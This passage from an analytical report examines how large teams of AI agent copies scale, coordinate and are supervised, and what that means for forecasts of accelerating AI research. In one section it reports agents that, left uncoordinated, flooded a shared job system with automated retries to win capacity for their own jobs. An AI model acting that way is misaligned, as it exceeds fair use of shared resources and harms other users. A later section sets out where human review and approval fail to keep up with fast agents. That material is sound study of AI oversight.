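Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the solution to the easier problem. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them in new prompts. It also switched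 the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The strict check came at the end, whereas the Fermat projects had applied it to each piece along the way.

Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. For 10,000 agents over 88 hours, that averages about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour, with one message for every 48,000 output tokens. These averages are rough because some messages and tokens probably came from other groups, and the successful group may not have had 10,000 members from the start.

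Even so, the agents could not have worked as one big conversation. If every message had gone to everyone, each agent would have received about 30,000 messages an hour, or 3 million tokens at 100 tokens per message. Most messages must have gone to a small part of the group, or most agents must have ignored them. Agents on the other problems sent one message for every 77,000 tokens, so the Navier–Stokes agents communicated more often, though still rarely.

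| Team | Agents | Time | Tokens written | Tokens per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | 26,000 |
| Fermat, September | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | probably over 200,000 |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | 70,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 148,000 |

The figure for September assumes fewer than 100 agents. The Navier–Stokes agents each wrote about twice as much per hour as the thousand Fermat agents, so there is no sign that the larger team spent more of its time waiting. OpenAI has not published how much of their writing contributed to the proof. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens from the whole effort would cost $15 million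 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

### Rules that reduced collisions

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by Cursor, compares two ways to organise a large team. An old and a new version of Cursor's system each tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. Cursor scored the results with millions of database queries that the agents did not know about.

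With the model Grok 4.5, the old team saved about 68,000 changes in two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of them. The team had also built three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. Cursor stopped the run. The new team had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, and its most contested file had 47.

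In the new version, agents called planners split the goal into a tree of tasks and never write code, while workers carry out single tasks and never plan. Lin suspects that this helps mainly by saving context, more than by letting agents work in parallel. A planner's context does not fill up with details, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow job. Planners must make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. They record each decision in a shared document, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to it that the compiler checks.

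Workers handled merge conflicts badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own, so a neutral agent now resolves them. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it up. The agents also maintain a short guide to whatever surprised them, which every new agent receives when it starts. A length limit keeps the guide from using too much of the context.

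After four hours, the new teams passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. They also wrote much less code. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both versions eventually passed every test, the old one with 64,305 lines of code and the new one with 9,908.

Cursor had also built its own version-control system, which can handle about 1,000 changes a second. The system's speed cannot explain much of the improvement in the Grok run, because the new team saved only about 500 changes an hour. But Cursor introduced all the other rules together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered most.

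Lin suspects that reviewing was a major contributor. The reviewers differed in what they could see and sometimes in which model they ran, so they were less likely to miss the same errors. A copy of the same model can still be a useful reviewer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that its review system finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests, 58% of them severe. Many mistakes are evidently slips that a copy with a fresh context can catch, rather than misconceptions that all copies share.

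Several developers have also found that instructions alone are too weak. Microsoft says its Squad system for agent teams treats agents as disposable and memory as permanent, coordinates work through Git, and puts a rule in code whenever a prompt might not enforce it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. The groups did worse than one agent serving everybody. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped with the shared budget. For the food orders, using software to block agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again.

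Sometimes the best change is to use fewer agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to give a subagent's work back to the main agent.

### What the successful teams had in common

The compiler and Fermat projects fit the pattern found in smaller teams, because an agent could fix a failing test or prove a lemma whatever the others were doing. The compiler team got stuck on the Linux kernel, where it could see only one problem to work on, until Carlini found a way to divide it. OpenAI has said little about how its 10,000 agents divided the work within their group. It assigned different approaches to different groups, and only one approach had to succeed, so a dead end in one group did not set back the others.

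All these projects also had an automatic test for success. Cognition objects that most real software lacks such a simple test and depends on human taste and judgement. Even the groups that merged their work smoothly produced bad games, which supports this objection. Large teams of copies may therefore do much better at mathematics and compilers than at products whose quality only people can judge. Companies also have more reason to announce a proof than a failed run, so the published projects probably make large teams look more reliable than they are.

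They also don't show how much team size matters. The Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If output were proportional to the number of agents, 1,000 agents would have needed 880 hours. With the queueing and message costs used earlier to illustrate Gunther's law, 1,000 agents would have finished in under 13 hours, because a team of 10,000 is far beyond its best size. The actual result is compatible with either assumption.

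Luck adds to the uncertainty. If the chance of finding the proof was the same in every hour, one success after 88 hours gives a 95% interval for the average wait of one day to nearly five months. OpenAI's groups varied in size, but they also varied in prompts and approaches, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. The game-building experiment varied size under similar conditions, but it measured merged changes rather than the quality of the games.

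To measure the effect, somebody would have to run teams of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents several times each, with the same model, tools and starting material. The November version of Fermat would suit this well, because it has 60 fixed statements and a grader that can count how many a team has proved after each hour. At Fable 5.2's public price, the 2 billion output tokens of a full run would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the tokens the agents read.

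## What high speed adds: waiting, stale information and overload

A company with a fixed number of chips can use them to run more copies or to run each copy faster. Only faster copies shorten a chain of dependent steps. If a chain has 50 steps that each take an ordinary copy two minutes, a team of ordinary copies needs 100 minutes regardless of its size, while one copy that works ten times as fast needs 10. On a task that splits easily, the fast copy can also do the work of ten ordinary copies without messages or merge conflicts, as long as the material fits into its context.

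### Why fast copies use more of the chips

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. It can then use those weights for many copies at once, so the software groups copies into a batch, and each pass produces one token for every copy in the batch. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives total output per second as the batch size divided by the time per pass. Larger batches take longer per pass, but the time usually grows more slowly than the batch size. If a batch of 10 takes 8 milliseconds, the chip produces 1,250 tokens per second and each copy gets 125. If a batch of 100 takes 20 milliseconds, the chip produces 5,000 tokens per second, but each copy gets only 50.

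Running copies faster can sharply reduce how many of them a chip can serve. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describe a system in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the measured output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Dividing output per chip by speed per user shows that the same chips could serve about 300 times as many copies at the slower speed.

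Suppose a company has enough chips to run either 300 slow copies or one fast copy, and its task would take one slow copy 100 hours, including 5 hours of work that must be done serially.

| Use of the chips | Serial part | Remaining work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 slow copies | 5 h | 19 min | 5 h 19 min |
| One fast copy | 29 min | 9 h 8 min | 9 h 37 min |
| One fast copy, then 300 slow ones | 29 min | 19 min | 48 min |

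If the company has to choose one setting for the whole task, the fast copy is better only when more than about 9% of the work is serial. Switching partway through is much better than keeping either setting throughout, if the changeover is quick. According to SemiAnalysis, software can move ordinary AI chips between such roles from hour to hour, but a company that buys special high-speed chips fixes the split when it orders them.

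Faster output costs more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a million output tokens at $50, with half that price for batch work that can wait and double for fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. Speed has become cheaper. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for a 2.5-fold gain (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 times its standard speed, on special chips from Cerebras. Only selected customers could use it at first, but OpenAI now offers an Ultrafast mode to all users of GPT-6 Astra.

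Ordinary chips struggle to reach such speeds, especially with long contexts. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, no system tested on long agent tasks could reach 200 tokens per second per user with the large open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

### When thinking is no longer the slow part

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If the copies think 50 times as fast, the thinking takes 1.6 days and the project takes 21.6, so it finishes about 4.6 times as fast. Waiting's share of the time rises from 20% to 93%. Doubling the thinking speed again would save less than a day, while halving the length of the experiments would save ten.

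Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of waiting in *A2Optimizer*. Their agents tried to improve the software that serves a language model, and tested each change on a server with eight H100 chips. Each test took about 1.3 hours, well over half of it spent starting and warming up the system. In a 24-hour run, tests occupied the server for 18.8 hours. Up to eight changes could be in progress at once, but each of the eight slots was idle 89% of the time on average. Some of that idle time was spent waiting for slower teammates, since a change to the chips' low-level code took from 6 to 231 minutes to write. Adding agents would only have lengthened the queue for the server.

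Lee and colleagues sped up the tests instead. They built a simulator that could evaluate most changes in about four minutes on an ordinary processor, and used the server mainly to check the accepted ones. On average, this system matched the original method's best 24-hour result in about a quarter of the time, though the speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 15.1-fold across models and workloads. The agents also had to update the simulator with every change they made so that it still matched the software.

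A faster model removes some of the waiting. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With Ultrafast mode, OpenAI expects them to fit several rounds into a working day. This will work if the model's reading and writing took up most of the night, but much less well if running the experiments did.

### Review, release and use

When AI speeds up one stage of work and people remain responsible for a later one, their workload can grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had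 about twice as many changes to review on average. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The company kept its code moving mainly by bypassing human reviewers, who did not read twice as fast or twice as carefully. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

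This did no obvious damage, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. But reversals are a crude measure of damage, and He and colleagues could not measure outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. They also can't say how much of the doubling AI caused. They estimate that developers' own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase, and the rest of the increase affected everyone at the same time.

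The gain shrinks further between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many versions of their software.

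Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1 with equal weight, the output of a single stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

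Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. These figures assume equal weights for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, output always has a ceiling unless human effort rises too.

The same study also found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps during the first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

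### Acting on old information

At 10:00, agent A reads in the shared record that a program stores prices in euros, and starts writing code for invoices. At 10:02, agent B changes the prices to cents and updates the record. A finishes at 10:06 with code that matches the old record, so every invoice total is a hundred times too high. If A also based its test data on the old record, its tests will still pass.

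Speed alone does not make this more likely. Suppose each of 1,000 copies changes the record once an hour, and a copy works for six minutes on what it has read. The others make about 100 changes in that time. If one change in 200 affects something the copy relies on, the chance that its information goes out of date before it finishes is

1 − (1 − 1/200)^100 ≈ 39%

In a team of ten, the chance is under 1%. If every copy becomes ten times as fast, the team makes ten times as many changes per minute, but each copy works for only a tenth as long, so the chance stays at 39%.

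The risk rises when one step stays slow while the copies speed up. If the six minutes are spent on a test that a faster model cannot shorten, the other copies make about 1,000 changes while it runs, and the chance that at least one of them matters is over 99%. The same risk applies to a message waiting in a queue or a slow copy in a fast team.

In Lee and colleagues' original system, each accepted change could shift the software's bottleneck and make the earlier diagnosis out of date. The agents therefore worked in rounds that each began with a new diagnosis, and those that finished early had to wait. Starting new work at once would have required a new diagnosis after every accepted change, on a server already overloaded with tests. The simulator removed most of this conflict because it could diagnose the system without using the server.

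Where no simulator exists, a check at the end of the job, like those databases use, catches such a change only after the work is done. A copy can notice it sooner by splitting a long job into shorter ones and rereading the record between them. Each check takes tokens and time, so it makes sense to check most often when an error would be hard to undo.

### Two million requests for 117 jobs

Fast copies can also overload the resources they share. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

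Each agent had a reason to do this. When a place becomes free, the next request gets it, so an agent that asks 30 times a second will nearly always beat one that asks once a second. A short program can also keep asking without the model writing another token. Once every agent does the same, none has an advantage and the system has to handle all the requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it's unclear how much work the flood of requests prevented.

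Identical responses make a surge worse even when no agent is trying to get ahead. Suppose a service that can handle ten requests a second fails briefly, and 1,000 copies each try again after exactly one minute. They all return in the same second, so the service handles ten and refuses 990, which all wait another minute. The last copy gets through after about 100 minutes, even though the service is idle for 59 seconds of every minute. People would spread out their retries without meaning to, because some would try again at once and others much later.

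Random delays also spread the copies out. If each copy picks a random moment in the next 200 seconds, an average of five requests arrive per second. Some seconds will still get more than ten by chance, but the service will refuse only about four of the thousand requests, and the refused copies can pick another random moment. When copies don't know how many others are waiting, each can pick its delay from a short range and double that range after every refusal.

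An agent that prioritizes its own job may ignore such a rule, so the service also needs a rate limit, which caps how often each copy can send requests. Without a limit, 1,000 copies each sending 30 requests a second would send 30,000 a second in total. With a limit of one request per copy every ten seconds, they could send only 100 a second. Anthropic suggests that agents could also agree on rules in a shared forum, but whether they do depends on the model and its instructions.

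Companies that sell access to models already limit their customers in this way. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, a customer who exceeds the limit receives an error that includes a waiting time, and Anthropic's software then retries up to twice by default. If a thousand copies received the same waiting time, they would retry at the same time, so each should add a random delay.

OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide also advises customers using more than one million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, or some requests may run at standard speed. A team of a thousand agents that each read 100,000 tokens a minute would need 100 million tokens a minute. Starting from one million, the team would take about three hours to reach that rate within the guideline.

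### Supervising a team that outpaces its readers

A person who reads 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November together wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, so about 3,500 people would have been needed to read the output as fast as the agents wrote it.

People who delegate more to AI seem to get less review from others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share that another person had formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

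AI reviewers can take over some of the reading, though copies of the same model may miss the same errors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more AI-written changes. Its interviews suggest that developers adopt AI reviewers partly because they already have too much to review.

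Supervisors can instead read a random sample. If 5% of changes contain a certain kind of mistake, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a single change out of 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of that size has only a 6% chance of including it. Sampling is useful for judging the general quality of a team's work, but supervisors need another safeguard against rare, serious errors.

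People could require approval before certain actions. If each of 1,000 copies needs one approval an hour and each decision takes two minutes, the team needs 34 people who do nothing else. If the copies become ten times as fast and ask ten times as often, the team needs 334. With fewer people, the copies wait, and the facts behind a request may have changed by the time somebody reads it. Approval is practical only for a small share of actions, such as irreversible ones.

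For everything else, people have to set limits before the team starts. Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. If a supervisor takes five minutes to notice an alert and respond, a program that sends 30 requests a second will have sent 9,000 by then. With a limit of one request every ten seconds, it will have sent 30.

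## How research output grows with the number of copies

Two teams of bakers using the same recipe can bake twice as much bread as one, but two research teams that find the same algorithm are worth little more than one, because everyone can use an algorithm once somebody has written it down. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, builds his argument on this difference. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results.

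### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of researchers. Progress per year is then

dA/dt = θ · N^λ · A^φ

The constant θ sets the scale, and φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how much extra researchers add. It usually lies between 0, where they add nothing, and 1, where doubling the number of researchers doubles progress.

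| λ | Effect of doubling the copies | Progress of a million copies, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 32 times |

The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. If one copy and its experiments all ran ten times as fast, it would make ten times the progress whatever the value of λ. In SemiAnalysis' figures, the same chips can run either 300 slow copies or one copy about ten times as fast. The 300 copies make 17 times the progress of one slow copy if λ is 0.5, but only 4 times if λ is 0.25. The single fast copy makes more progress than the 300 when λ is below about 0.4, though this threshold is somewhat lower if its experiments take as long as before.

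Duplicated work doesn't follow a fixed λ, though assuming one is a convenient simplification. Suppose 1,000 equally useful discoveries are within reach, and each copy makes one of them at random.

| Team grows from | Different discoveries | Increase | λ that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 95 to 181 | 90% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 632 to 865 | 37% | 0.45 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 865 to 982 | 14% | 0.18 |

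Somebody who measured λ on the team of 100 would greatly overestimate what a team of 4,000 could do.

### What human research can tell us about λ

The density of computer chips grew at a roughly constant rate for decades, a trend called Moore's law. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, progress had become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, the extra researchers counted for only 4.2 times as much effort, so progress had become 4.2 times as hard. The long-run record fits either value of λ because it determines only the ratio λ/(1 − φ).

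Economists can estimate λ alone by looking at what happens soon after research spending changes, for example whether a firm files more patents after it spends more. But patents vary widely in value, and a firm may spend more because it has already found something promising. Forecasters therefore choose λ partly by judgement. In debates about AI, a λ of 0.4 counts as a harsh penalty, so 0.25 is harsher than most people would propose.

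Estimates based on human researchers may understate how much output grows as copies are added. Rival firms keep results secret and so repeat one another's work, while copies at one company can read the same experiment logs. A field that hires many more people may also have to accept less able ones, whereas copies are all equally able. But copies tend to have the same ideas, so they may duplicate more work than humans do.

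The number of AI researchers could also grow much faster than human research workforces have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing power available to AI, counting more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. Once AI researchers are as capable as people, a company could therefore run 18 times as many for the same money a little over a year later. The chip industry took about four decades to expand its research effort that much.

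### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is fixed at any value above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity, meaning how quickly or cheaply it can make each robot. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

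He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once and Anthropic's software for agent teams. At any moment, this technology sets a ceiling above which more research effort adds nothing. Raising the ceiling takes research, which is subject to the same ceiling.

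Trammell argues that adding chips would not remove the limit in AI research, because a company could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they use the results of one experiment to choose the next. A single training run is also a long chain of calculations, which extra chips cannot shorten indefinitely.

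This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress keeps accelerating because the better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. In the standard theory, the historical record can show whether this would happen. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, each improvement adds more than enough researchers to find the next. Trammell argues that forecasters also need to know how fast the ceiling rises.

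| How fast the ceiling rises | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | An explosion, as in the standard theory |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, but no continuing acceleration |

He concedes that the switch from people to copies could raise the ceiling greatly, because copies start with identical weights and contexts and need no years of education. But he expects this gain to come only once. Suppose a company has 1,000 copies and useful work for up to 10,000. If the number of copies grows tenfold a year while the ceiling doubles, the copies pass the ceiling after about 17 months. After three years the company has a million copies but useful work for only 80,000. Even if the switch raised the initial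 ceiling a hundredfold, to a million, the copies would pass it after 4.3 years.

These growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. Cursor went from a system that wasted most of its twenty agents to one that kept hundreds busy, which suggests that the ceiling can rise quickly at first. But most of that gain came from fixing obvious faults, and later gains may be harder to find.

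### Forecasts of strong acceleration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that each year the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and models become ten times as efficient. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

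A fixed λ weakens this argument surprisingly little. Suppose progress has been steady while research effort grew 4% a year, and effort then starts growing 25-fold a year. Under Jones' equation, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 9 months if λ is 1, 18 months if it is 0.5 and three years if it is 0.25. The delay is fairly short because a lower λ also implies that progress had been getting harder more slowly than it seemed. A ceiling on the number of useful copies could weaken the argument much more, since copies above it would add nothing.

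Many forecasts combine λ and φ in a single number, r, rather than applying a separate penalty for parallel work. This number relates growth in technology to growth in research inputs, and in Jones' equation it equals λ/(1 − φ). With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. An Epoch AI growth model also combines parallelizability and the growing difficulty of finding ideas in one measure of returns. Combining them is reasonable if copies duplicate work about as much as the researchers in the historical data did, but a constant r can't represent a one-time gain or a ceiling.

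In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 20% chance that more than ten years of AI progress will happen in under a year. They explicitly model diminishing returns to parallel labour, and their result is sensitive to how strong they assume this effect is.

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does use a separate penalty. In its original version, λ is about 0.5 for coding, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as ten times as much. The model then combines this labour with computing power for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. If the two have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, the model's typical settings give these gains in the rate of experiments:

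| Increase in coding labour | Without the penalty | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6.7 times | 2.9 times |
| Million-fold | 43 times | 13 times |
| Unlimited | 88 times | 88 times |

The equal weights are only for illustration. The forecasters were very unsure of the gain from unlimited coding labour, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times.

The penalty doesn't apply to research taste, the ability to choose experiments that teach a lot. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, and in the model it improves as AI becomes more capable. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, there was a 38% chance that better taste alone would sustain acceleration. Progress in the model can therefore be very fast even if extra copies add little. Trammell also accepts that better taste could speed up progress, since his ceiling limits how many researchers can work at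 once but not how good each one can become.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed how the model predicts when AI can replace human programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The original version used the length of the tasks AI could do, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one uncertain parameter in that version could move the date from 2028 to 2049. An error in λ may therefore have mattered less to the forecast than other errors.

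Tasks that only people can do create a different ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research capacity that unlimited computing power could produce:

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.25, unlimited copies could multiply research capacity by at most 22 if people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, and by at most 464 if they had to do a hundredth. More capable models raise this ceiling, while more efficient models allow more copies without raising it. Full automation would remove this ceiling, but Trammell's ceiling would remain.

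### Speed or problem-solving power

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that very large teams will bring dramatic gains in ability. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that extra agents increase speed more than problem-solving power.

How much this distinction matters depends on why a single copy fails. Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on any given day. One copy would need almost three years on average, while a thousand independent copies would have a 63% chance of solving it on the first day. Strictly speaking, the team has added only speed, but someone who needs the answer this week has gained a new ability. If the model can never produce the key idea, its chance is zero, and adding copies won't help.

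In tests, repeated attempts solve many problems that a single attempt misses, provided somebody can recognise the right answer, but Chen found some problems that 67 different models all failed to solve. Ten thousand agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but their model was also stronger than any the public could use, so the result doesn't show how much the number of copies helped.

Others expect teams to far outperform their members. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, likewise sees the frontier of AI in what a colony of models can accomplish. Naam could accept that a colony finishes more work than any one model. Refuting him would require showing that a team solves problems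 its best member could not solve alone, even with the team's total computing budget and enough time.

### AI research inside the laboratories

The most detailed public evidence on AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

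Both figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against a ceiling close to present levels.

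Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must increase research labour to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only labour, it must multiply labour by the square of that speedup, or by four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve.

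Cotra stresses that this is like every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, not like each of them having a team of ten. With λ at 0.5, Anthropic would have needed a hundred times as many researchers for the same effect, and with λ at 0.25, ten thousand times as many. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough. But AI assistants can help by being faster, more capable or more numerous, so the estimate doesn't show how much the number of copies contributed.

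The finding surprised the AI Futures Model forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it to mean that AI had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They conclude that their model was wrong but can't yet say why. Its λ may have been too low, but there are many other possible explanations.

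In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

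The two statements may be compatible. If progress is getting harder, AI could contribute a great deal while the overall rate stays the same, just as the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent work, or describing the same facts more favourably.

OpenAI's figures suggest that such evidence may not yet come from very large teams. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers supervise 3.14 agent-workdays for each eight-hour day they work. If an agent-workday is also eight hours, that is about one agent per researcher running around the clock. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If the number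 of copies also rose 100-fold and λ is 0.5, their research output would rise tenfold.

### Measuring λ on a small language model

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The results could show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

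The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment but did not vary the size of the team. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, that spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps. They carried out about 10,000 training runs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

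Prime Intellect later compared more models on a version of the task that started from 3,290 steps and had a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, saving 280 steps in the first 24 hours but needing more than a week to save another 284. Although unrelated to team size, this slowdown would distort a comparison of teams over a fixed period, because a larger team would reach the hard part sooner and seem less productive.

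Researchers could avoid this by measuring how long each team takes to reach the same number of steps. In Jones' equation, that time is proportional to N^(−λ) if all the teams start from the same point. Ten agents would need about a third of one agent's time if λ is 0.5, and a little over half if it is 0.25. If a thousand agents were no faster than a hundred, the speedup from adding agents would have reached its limit.

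Computing power for the experiments would be a problem. The two agents used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips in two weeks, or about 21 chips per agent running continuously. A thousand agents working the same way would need about 21,000 chips. With fewer, they would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the results would reflect the chip shortage more than the limits of coordination.

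The paper behind Trammell's report suggests a less resource-intensive approach: studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently of one another, separate teams could have found them at the same time, but if some are useful only in combination with others, researchers probably had to find them in order. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar small model over two days. It found about 20 improvements whose effects added up to a gain of roughly 11%. Additive effects seem to favour parallel work, but the agent found the improvements one after another, and it may have found some of the later ones only because of earlier results.

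## When copies stop being identical

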